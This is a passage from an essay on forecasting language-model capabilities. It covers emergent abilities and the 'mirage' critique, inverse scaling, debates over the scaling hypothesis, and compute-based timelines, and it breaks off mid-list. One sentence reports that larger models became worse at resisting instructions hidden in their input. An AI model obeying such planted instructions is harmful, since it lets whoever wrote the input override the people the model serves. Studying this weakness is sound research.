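If Ganguli and colleagues are right, a developer can be fairly confident that a larger model will be worth building without knowing what it will be able to do. They were particularly concerned about harmful abilities, which tests on smaller models might miss. They also pointed out that, even after a model is in use, people may not discover a skill until someone happens to ask for it.

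### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, they looked for scores that stay near chance until models reach some scale and then rise well above chance. They also counted techniques that help only large models, such as having the model write out its reasoning. The table gives some of their examples.

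| Ability | First seen in | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Comparing a word's meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
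| Doing better on maths problems by writing out steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Doing better on 8-digit addition by writing out steps, after training to do so | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |

These thresholds show where researchers first saw a skill, and some soon fell. In one study, training on written instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got it to work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. WiC is an even clearer case. A better prompt had already worked for GPT-3 before PaLM succeeded at a larger size, so at least part of the apparent threshold came from the way researchers asked the question. PaLM's success had looked like evidence that scale alone was enough, without the change of design that OpenAI had suggested.

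Wei and colleagues also wrote that nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. This is nearly true by definition if the forecaster only has a score that stays flat across those models. But a forecaster might have been able to predict the gain from some other measurement of the same models.

### Measuring suddenness on BIG-bench

BIG-bench, with its more than 200 tasks, allowed researchers to ask how common sudden gains were. Its creators had a score for steady improvement, "linearity", and one for sudden improvement, "breakthroughness". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), give the formula for sudden improvement, which amounts to:

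suddenness = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The formula divides the difference between the highest and lowest scores by the median size of a step, which is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The result is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest. One very large step increases the difference but hardly changes the median, so the formula is sensitive to jumps. If eight models improve in equal steps, the result is 7. GPT-3's HellaSwag scores give about 6, and its three-digit addition scores give about 320. But the formula uses only the order of the models' sizes, so a wide gap in size between two models can make a steady trend look sudden.

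Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, according to how scores changed with model size. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks and suddenly on 67, and for 42 of those 67 the jump appeared only with PaLM. On another 45 tasks, no model did better than guessing, and the remaining 40 fit none of these patterns. Sudden gains were therefore common, at least with so few model sizes on each graph.

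Knowing the type of task did little to help predict which tasks would show sudden gains. Analogies, word meanings and truthfulness had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks, while logical reasoning did not stand out. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, which surprised the researchers because GPT-3's arithmetic was among the first known examples of emergence.

Loss may be a better guide to sudden gains than model size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares 12 BIG-bench tasks on which performance improved steadily with 6 on which it improved suddenly. Performance on those 6 rose sharply once perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, fell below 8, equivalent to a loss of about 2.1 nats per token. This could help forecasters because loss is predictable. But researchers found the threshold only after the models had crossed it, and it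 would differ with another vocabulary or test text.

### The argument that emergence is a mirage

Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. If a model has to write a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability p^5.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
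|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by the same amount and the average number of wrong digits falls by one, but the exact score rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. A graph of exact answers can therefore seem to jump suddenly even if the loss on each token falls smoothly with model size and p rises smoothly. Tests with few questions exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets 0.2% of answers right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

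"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains could result from the way answers are scored, using four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. When only exact answers counted but the test included many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

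"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-bench results to examine models that could not be tested directly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed appeared under two scoring methods: exact match, and multiple choice with credit only if the model rates the right option most probable. When the paper replaced the multiple-choice score for Google's LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. The paper also created jumps deliberately. Small image-recognition networks improved smoothly at classifying single pictures, but seemed to gain a sudden ability when credit required classifying several pictures correctly.

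"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that someone who examines enough combinations of task, score and model family will find some jumps by chance. It puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its own figures of 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families multiply to 88,000, which is still enough to expect some jumps by chance.

The argument explains some of GPT-3's jump in addition, but perhaps not all of it. If we treat each three-digit sum as three independent digits, the cube root of the score is an estimate of p, the chance of getting each digit right. This gives 0.11 for the smallest model, 0.21 at 6.7 billion parameters, 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 for GPT-3. So p rose by about 0.1 while size grew more than fiftyfold, then more than doubled when size doubled. The estimate is crude, because about half of these sums have four digits and GPT-3 does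 not write digit by digit, but the curve still bends noticeably.

### What the reply leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of emergence are illusory, but not that emergence is impossible. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought this work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

People often need the whole answer to be correct. If a model gets one digit of a bank transfer amount wrong, the customer sends the wrong amount, and getting the other digits right doesn't help. For such a user, a jump in exact answers is a real change in what the model can do, even if the improvement behind it is gradual.

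A forecaster could in principle predict p, the chance that a model gets each step right, and use it to calculate the model's score on the whole task, but small errors in p matter a great deal on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and all must be right, a model succeeds 13% of the time at p = 0.98, 37% at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a model may notice and correct its own mistakes, so raising p to the number of steps may not give the right score.

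Converting a smooth measure back into the score people want is hard in practice too. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a word-unscrambling task. The number of token corrections improved steadily at first, then levelled off, and did not track the exact-match score well. The paper also tried another measure of partial success and concluded that even a precise forecast of it would give too noisy an estimate of the exact-match score to be useful.

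In multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a tempting wrong one 12%, and a larger model gives them 20% and 22%. The larger model has doubled the probability of the right answer but still gets the question wrong. On three BIG-bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, then separated at about the size where accuracy rose. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict when they separate, which the loss on right answers alone does not show.

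Some jumps also remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark, by accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a more theoretical counterexample, a retrieval problem that a network with too few layers for a given difficulty cannot solve, however its answers are scored. This proves that genuine thresholds can exist, but not that they explain many of the jumps on ordinary benchmarks.

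### Smooth curves from more models

Many apparent jumps may have come from a shortage of models. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth S-curve can look like a step. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) filled in the gaps with 77 publicly available models from 21 families.

Training compute is a poor common scale for such a mixture, because some developers get much more ability from the same compute. They therefore looked for a few underlying abilities that would explain each model's scores on standard benchmarks. One general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together for about 97%. Their model has two parts:

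ability = a × log(compute) + b

score on a new task = S-curve(weighted sum of abilities)

The constants a and b differ between model families, but the S-curve is the same for all of them.

They then tried to predict scores on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curve to 47 models that used no more training compute than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the scores of the 30 models above that limit. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the limit because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores. The scores followed smooth S-curves, and the predictions were much more accurate than ones based on compute alone.

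Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well, and because they were made in advance, they are better evidence than a back-test.

However, the weaker models already scored slightly above chance on some of these tasks, so the curve could be extrapolated from those scores. The method also predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on others, so anyone using it for a future model still has to predict that model's general ability. Finally, it needs dozens of models, and forecasters in 2020 had eight, so they could not have used it to make these predictions about GPT-3's successors.

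### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks. On TruthfulQA, for example, the larger versions of GPT-3 repeated more human falsehoods. To find more such tasks, researchers ran a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Inverse Scaling*. They tested the 99 submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that covered five orders of magnitude of compute. They awarded 11 third prizes but did not award any second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize.

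McKenzie and colleagues suggested four causes:

- Large models rely more on what they learned in training, even when the prompt contradicts it. When a prompt asked them to repeat a sentence exactly, they more often corrected its spelling mistakes.
- They imitate errors that are common in human writing, such as mistakes in logic.
- They do an easier task that resembles the real one. If a question has a "not" added to it, they may answer the original question.
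- They learn the wrong lesson from the examples. In one task, every bet in the examples that was worth taking also happened to win. Larger models then judged the final bet by its result instead of its odds.

People found most of these tasks easy. But the contest paid participants to search for failures, so the 11 winners are weak evidence of how common the pattern is.

Many of the trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports Google's tests of the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. As the models got larger, performance kept getting worse on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved. When Google put a worked example in the prompt, the four that had kept getting worse also recovered or levelled off.

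Google's explanation is that each task contains an easy distraction as well as the real problem. Small models can't do either, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distraction and score worse than guessing, and large models learn to ignore it. This fits the results, but a forecaster could not have used it to predict how large a model had to be to ignore the distraction. PaLM's scores recovered, but this didn't mean that it had solved the tasks. On a test of whether models obey instructions hidden in their input, performance first improved with size and then got worse.

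A forecaster who extended the downward trends in mid-2022 would therefore have been wrong about the direction of most of them within months. Extrapolating the average over many tests was much safer.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes such abilities as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. It also discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces emergent abilities as sudden, then describes the suddenness as contested.

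*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that pass-or-fail scores can create false jumps, so it uses only continuous measures. Several of these, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in small models. This makes it more plausible that models sometimes reorganise suddenly, but it doesn't show that small models can predict when a large one will acquire a particular skill.

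The more practical advances have come from measuring weak models more finely. The 2025 work on generative evaluations, for example, counts their rare successes. This method requires someone to choose a task and write the questions first, so it can't reveal a skill that nobody has thought to test.

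## Arguments about what scale could achieve

Since new skills could appear with little warning, people could not be sure from smaller models' scores what a much larger one would do. They therefore also argued from general premises about what a program must learn to predict text, and what it could never learn from text. These arguments seldom included dates or numbers, but they affected how people interpreted the curves.

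### Why better prediction might require reasoning

Gwern Branwen set out the case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that people rely on logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of the physical world when they write, so a reader who has them too can predict their text better. A model can predict text fairly well without them because it learns the easy regularities first, but these eventually run out. Branwen gave rough figures for the loss at each stage, in bits per character.

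| What the model has learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words occur together | below 3 |
| How to write sentences that make sense | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| As much as a person | about 0.7 |

Language models first learn things that improve nearly every prediction, and later learn things that matter only occasionally. For example, one model might guess at random whether a character called Janelle is "he" or "she", while another always gets it right. Branwen estimated that their losses would differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. When a model predicts nearly as well as a person, its remaining mistakes are ones like expecting ice cream to melt in a freezer, and he argued that it has to learn something about freezers to stop making them.

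He also had to explain why a model would learn general rules when it could memorise examples. He argued that memorising takes less space only when there are few examples. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a method of addition, but the web contains far more sums than that. With enough text, the network can predict them in less space by learning the method. This would explain why a large model might acquire a skill that a small one lacks, and why it might do so suddenly.

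Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a simple network design that scales, they need only make it larger and train it on more data. He thought DeepMind held a weaker version, expecting to invent the parts of an intelligent system one at a time and then scale up each part.

He acknowledged that the argument had gaps. It had long struck him as a magic trick, because it shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand the world but not that anyone could build one in practice. Training might need more text than exists, or a model might use all its capacity on facts and style. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss had kept falling as predicted, whereas he had expected the curve to bend by about 100 billion parameters. That is good evidence about the next increase in size, but weaker evidence about whether the trend would continue until models predict text as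 well as humans do. He said he didn't know what larger models would learn and knew of nobody who did.

He also mixed units in one calculation. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits per token and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was about 25%, ignoring differences in the test text. He then projected a further drop of about 30% for a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. With the units corrected, that drop is slightly larger than the previous one, but his figures made it look smaller, which made his case look weaker than it was.

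### The limits that GPT-3's developers expected

Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, were less confident that prediction would be enough, and wrote that it might already be reaching its limits. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, even though it did well on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical knowledge. It was also trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, which suggested that it learned inefficiently.

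Each proposed remedy was meant to address a particular weakness. Human judgements could teach a model which mistakes matter, reinforcement learning could train it to pursue a goal, as a useful assistant must, and images could supply some of what text leaves out about the physical world. These doubts concerned one way of training a model and included no estimate of how far that method would improve models before reaching its limits.

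### Whether text is enough

Brown and colleagues cited *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) for the last of these points, which makes a more general objection. People learn language while seeing things, handling them and dealing with each other, and they don't write down what they expect everyone to know. Bisk and colleagues distinguished five sources of experience: small collections of text, the whole internet, perception, physical action and social life. Most language research relied on the second, and they thought it was reaching diminishing returns.

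Bisk and colleagues had weak numerical evidence for their conclusion that the gains from scale were shrinking quickly. On LAMBADA, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. GPT-3, about ten times larger than the biggest of these, scored 8 points higher and still missed about a quarter of the questions. By these figures, the latest tenfold increase in size had gained more than the previous one. GPT-3 also scored 86.4% with a better prompt, so much of its remaining error was due to the prompt.

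Their sample questions illustrate what each kind of experience should add. Someone who has only read about oranges may know that they roll like baseballs, but not how hard one can squeeze them. A system that has watched many videos should be able to judge whether a car will fit through a tunnel. But they expected even that system to fail when asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it has never thrown one. Such tests are hard to interpret because people can write down the answers. A model that has read a description of how plates fly might get the frisbee question right, but still be unable to answer the same question about an object that nobody had described.

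Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends by it, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding means working out the intention from the expression. If the training data contain only expressions, they argued, nothing in the data shows what speakers intend by them.

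"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. It illustrates this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk easily. When the other islander describes a catapult she has built from coconuts, it can get away with "Cool idea, great job!", because it has seen that reply before. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a stick or a bear is.

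By Bender and Koller's definition, the octopus lacks meaning even if all its replies are useful, so the definition alone doesn't show that it would give bad advice about the bear. That conclusion also requires that the text it has seen doesn't contain enough information to work out a good answer. This is plausible for two islanders' chatter, but less so for the web, which includes survival guides, physics textbooks and discussions of bears. Bender and Koller tried the question on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" That is fair evidence about GPT-2, but it doesn't show that larger models would also fail, as an argument from principle requires.

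They also argued that a model that sees only valid Java code, with no examples of what the programs do when they run, has no way to learn what the code means. But ordinary training text also includes code published next to explanations and sample output. Tamkin and colleagues report that some participants at the October 2020 workshop thought GPT-3's mixture of prose, tables and code already counted as several kinds of data.

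Others at the workshop doubted that understanding was the right thing to ask about. They mentioned a man who had won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French. This is a strong reply for someone forecasting what models will do, since a model could be useful without understanding in Bender and Koller's sense. But it doesn't address whether the model would cope with situations its training text had not prepared it for.

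### A disappointing paper

In late May 2020, nostalgebraist (2020), an admirer of language models who worked in machine learning and had used GPT-2 heavily, published a blog post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He thought the real discovery, that a much larger network gains surprising abilities, had come with GPT-2, and that GPT-3 repeated it at a larger scale.

He was especially sceptical about few-shot prompting. On one graph of SuperGLUE scores, a single example helped but further ones added little, which didn't look to him like learning. For arithmetic, OpenAI had put 50 solved problems in the prompt. Someone who can add should need far fewer to recognise the task, so he doubted that OpenAI was measuring the ability to learn something new. He was more impressed by a test in which OpenAI defined six invented words, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast. GPT-3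 used each one correctly in a sentence, but OpenAI had not turned the test into a proper benchmark.

Nostalgebraist based his forecast on the graphs for individual tests. On WiC, ANLI, PIQA and most of the reading tests, he saw scores that had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters and were still well below those of models fine-tuned for the task. He expected fine-tuning always to be the better choice in practice, because spending a few days labelling examples usually gave him better results than anything else.

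A critic in the comments replied that a flat curve could precede a jump, as it had in arithmetic, and that nostalgebraist had made no definite prediction that GPT-3 could have contradicted. Both complaints have some force. Performance on WiC soon turned out to depend partly on finding a better prompt. But one can say of any flat curve that it may jump later, so the critic's prediction was no more definite than nostalgebraist's.

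The GPT-3 paper affected readers differently depending on what they had expected. In the discussion of *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, one reader put the chance that language models could be scaled up at 60% before GPT-3 and 90% after it. The same reader raised the probability that some kind of transformative AI was less than five years away only from 20% to 30%. The difference is sensible, because GPT-3 was direct evidence about scaling language models but only indirect evidence about when transformative AI would arrive.

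### The grape juice and the bathing suit

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3's grasp of the world by giving it the beginnings of short everyday stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 wrote that the owner cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's suit is stained, and GPT-3 wrote that he wore a bathing suit to court.

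Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 had learned how words go together but not about the things they describe, such as juice or courtrooms. They thought it had a character die after drinking juice because, in written text, a death often follows when someone who can't smell a drink swallows it anyway. GPT-2 had failed in the same ways, so they concluded that a hundred times more data had made the model more fluent but not trustworthy.

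There was little evidence for that comparison. Measuring the effect of scale requires giving both models the same questions, but of the six examples in their article, they identified only one, about clothes left at a dry cleaner's, as a question that Marcus had already put to GPT-2. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a forum post, describes a test of GPT-3 on questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, such as how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each. GPT-3 answered all of them well, in a prompt that presented the answers as Stephen Hawking's.

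The marking was also open to dispute. Many of the prompts read like the start of a story, and nostalgebraist complained that Marcus and Davis had marked good fiction as nonsense. Marcus and Davis acknowledged that GPT-3 could get the grape juice question right if the prompt explained the task and offered two answers, "dangerous" and "safe". This doesn't show much, since guessing would be right half the time. But their main reply was that users can't know in advance which wording will work. Even if GPT-3 has the knowledge, a person who needs a correct answer can't rely on getting it.

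In 2022 several people repeated old tests on newer versions of GPT-3. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes one test, about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. An earlier version had made up an explanation about the North Korean economy, but the newer one answered every time that there was no known reason. The blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in *GPT-3, Bloviator* and got four correct answers.

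In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out that repeating only the tests GPT-3 had failed can show improvement but not decline. They ran 80 examples covering nearly the whole original set. GPT-3 succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% of the tests in 2020, but with so few examples the 5-point difference could be due to chance. GPT-3 had also got worse at some things. Asked how many frogs there are if six are on a log, two leave and three join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven, and the 2022 version answered five.

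The small overall change is some evidence against the suspicion in the title of *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*. The questions had been public for almost two years, so the score should have risen more if OpenAI had been correcting known failures one by one. The score also understates the improvement, because Davis and Marcus marked strictly. They failed one answer, about soup without a spoon, only because GPT-3 suggested that the customer might ask for a fork. They agreed that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers and that its errors were subtler. However, OpenAI had changed GPT-3's training and had not announced a larger model, so these retests did not measure the effect of scale.

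### Was deep learning hitting a wall?

Marcus made his broadest attack in March 2022, in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and that they describe how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. He also thought the trend might already be faltering. DeepMind had found that its larger Gopher models improved little on some measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Google had found that larger versions of LaMDA were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

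He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the kind of exact operation that ordinary software performs. A rule such as x = y + 2 works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried, while a network may fail on inputs unlike its training data. He cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a program based on symbols beat the best neural network by about three to one. He also counted DeepMind's AlphaGo as a hybrid, since it combined a network with a traditional search through possible moves.

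The first part of this argument was sound, and OpenAI's own researchers had made similar points in 2020. The claim that progress was already faltering turned out to be wrong. A month later PaLM improved on GPT-3 on most tests, and a year later GPT-4 improved on PaLM. Even in March 2022 the evidence was mixed. For example, larger versions of GPT-3 had repeated more falsehoods on TruthfulQA, but the largest Gopher did better than chance. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence, a narrower claim that could still be true after years of rapid progress.

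### Did GPT-3 continue a trend or break one?

People who took scale seriously also disagreed about what GPT-3 had shown. In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, debated whether AI would transform the world gradually or in sudden leaps. Christiano, who expected gradual change, thought GPT-3 fitted his view much better than Yudkowsky's. Another participant supported him with a graph of loss on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, on which GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend.

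Branwen replied that this answer was precise but addressed the wrong question. He said people cared about GPT-3 because it could follow instructions and learn from examples, not because of its loss on newspaper text, and he knew of no one who had predicted in 2018 that this would happen at a particular size. No one could use the graph to predict at what loss a model would be able to break into computers, or how much money the next improvement would earn. He also objected to treating a trend as an explanation. In his view, a long, steady trend consists of many separate advances, each of which speeds up and then levels off, and the trend continues only if someone finds the next advance.

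Yudkowsky agreed, writing that even if the world ended, someone might be able to look back and find smooth underlying curves. He argued that these curves would have helped only if people had known beforehand which points on them mattered. Christiano answered that researchers extrapolate performance on useful tasks as well as loss, and that he was happy to predict benchmarks, revenue or the jobs that AI would do. He said Yudkowsky should propose better measures if he thought these were the wrong ones.

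Part of the disagreement came from whether each side tracked progress by model size or by release. Three-digit addition may improve along a smooth, steep curve as models grow, but OpenAI went from 13 to 175 billion parameters in one step, and the score went from 8% to 80%. This continued the trend for someone plotting scores against size, but looked like a sudden new skill to someone waiting for the next release. A forecaster can accept both descriptions but still has to decide which one fits the question. Another participant pointed out that revenue is a poor way to decide, since every new product jumps from no sales to some.

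The rest of the disagreement was about whether any measure that improves smoothly predicts the things people care about. Later evidence favours Christiano on averages over many tests and Branwen on particular skills. Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to turn their views into bets, though they eventually gave different odds on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

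### The workshop's questions in late 2026

After the October 2020 workshop, Tamkin and colleagues listed research questions, including whether scale would lead to strong causal reasoning, symbol manipulation, common sense and robustness to a wider range of inputs, or whether these would need different techniques. The answers now differ a good deal.

On **causal reasoning**, some participants had argued that language models were bound to pick up accidental correlations. Another replied that enough text would contain "natural experiments", in which something changes for an unrelated reason, and that a model could learn about causes from these as economists do. The leading models of late 2026 can find and repair software faults by changing a program, running it and checking whether the fault has gone, so they can reason about causes in at least one practical field. However, developers no longer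 rely on text alone, and models that test their changes are performing their own experiments, so nobody knows whether they could have learned to do this just by reading.

**Symbol manipulation** has the clearest answer. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers but couldn't reverse the letters of a word. By November 2026, OpenAI's models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics, according to its chief scientist's post on pretraining loss. A single wrong step can ruin a long proof, so these results are very hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks can only approximate. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Branwen had suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement because models were getting better at writing code and at reasoning in words. He also argued that developers could combine the models with a search through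 possible proofs, so he was not expecting the improvement from size alone.

The old common-sense benchmarks are nearly saturated. GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag in 2023, though it did less well on the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande. Marcus and Davis's open-ended stories are harder than multiple-choice questions, but by 2022 models gave absurd answers to them less often. Their 2020 claim that GPT-3 had no grasp of the world now looks weaker than their complaint that users couldn't tell when it would go wrong. A high average score doesn't resolve that problem, because a model that is right 95% of the time can still fail on the case that matters to a particular user.

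The case for scale has the least support on **robustness**. Workshop participants had in mind both adversarial examples, which confuse a machine but not a person, and rare but important cases. Branwen predicted in 2022 that the largest image models would no longer be fooled by adversarial examples. In a note added in 2025, he marked this "not yet proven" and wrote that researchers had abandoned the work, partly because the field had turned to smaller models. He had also expected scale to naturally produce models that keep learning while in use. By 2025 he considered this well supported by research, but developers were not yet using it.

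### Scale combined with other methods

The mathematical results do not confirm the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. Testing it would require training a model only to predict text, on a very large scale, and comparing it with people, which no one has done. After GPT-3, developers trained models on human judgements, on images and by reinforcement learning, as Brown and colleagues had suggested. From 2024 they also trained models to reason at length before answering, and they connected them to tools such as search engines and programs that run code.

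Comparing two OpenAI models gives some idea of how much these additions matter. IT之家 reported that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores much higher on an index of general capability, so better text prediction can't explain the difference. But the OpenAI model that began to solve open problems had a much lower pretraining loss than either, so the additions did not replace progress in prediction. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that lower loss came from scale.

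Branwen's expectations were broader than the strong hypothesis. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wondered whether people would soon be discussing a model a hundred times larger, trained on text, images and video, at the core of a system that learned thousands of tasks by reinforcement. The answer in a note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." This passage would count as a correct forecast, but the claim that simple networks need only more data and compute remains unsettled.

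The doubters' claims have the same problem. Bender and Koller wrote about systems trained only on text, and today's leading models are trained on more than text, so their success doesn't refute the argument. Marcus asked for hybrids, and if AlphaGo was a hybrid, so is a neural network that writes a program and runs it on an ordinary computer. But he also wanted developers to build on knowledge that people had already put into symbolic form, and developers have mostly let networks learn it from scratch instead.

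The most important question for forecasting was how hard it would be to add what pure text prediction lacked. Brown and colleagues listed human feedback as a remedy in May 2020, and within two years OpenAI was selling InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. Someone who accepted every objection to pure text prediction in 2020 could still have expected rapid progress if they thought the remedies would come quickly. Doubters usually explained why scale would not be enough, but seldom estimated how long the remedies would take.

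## Long-range models: compute, brains and scenarios

Arguments about what a model can learn from text rarely included dates. To get a date, forecasters chose a target far beyond the next model, estimated how much compute it would take, and worked out when somebody could afford it. In 2020 they focused mostly on the target, though how fast training would get cheaper turned out to matter more.

### The price of predicting text like a person

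One commenter in a forum discussion of GPT-3 chose a simple target, a model that predicts text as well as people do. The commenter guessed that people would have about half of GPT-3's loss, or 0.86 nats per token, and put this into the compute law from the GPT-3 paper:

2.57 × (3,640 × x)^−0.048 = 0.86

Here x, the multiple of GPT-3's compute that the model would need, is about 2.2 million. If GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, this model would have cost roughly $10 trillion in 2020.

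The commenter based the date on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, which the commenter interpreted as showing that the cost of a given level of performance halves every 16 months. At that rate, going from $10 trillion to $1 billion takes a little over 13 halvings, or about 18 years, so a large company could afford the model around 2038. If the cost halves every 8 months instead, it takes about 9 years, which puts the date at 2029.

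However, the 16-month figure covers only algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it takes to reach a fixed score, and left out the falling price of computation. If that price halves every two and a half years, the total cost halves about every 10 months, and the model costs $1 billion by late 2031.

The target is just as uncertain. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small change in the estimate of human-level loss greatly changes the forecast. If that level were 0.95 nats instead of 0.86, the model would need about an eighth of the compute, and the projected date would move from 2038 to 2034. If part of the loss is impossible to remove, as later formulas assume, reaching the target could take far more compute. Another participant doubted that the target meant much, since a model could beat people at predicting words through superhuman memory or by analysing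 an author's vocabulary.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra attempted a much more thorough estimate for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that this meant an economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) put Open Philanthropy's wealth at $20 billion, so the foundation's view of when such a model would arrive affected a lot of money.

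She first estimated how much compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020, using the human brain as a guide. Her central calculation has five steps:

1. The brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. This estimate came from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as perhaps 1 to 10 operations.
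2. A transformative model needs about ten times as much, or 10^16 operations a second, because the things people design are usually less efficient than their natural equivalents. An eye, for example, captures more detail than a camera and is smaller and cheaper to make.
3. A neural network running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3, if it used each parameter about as heavily as existing networks do.
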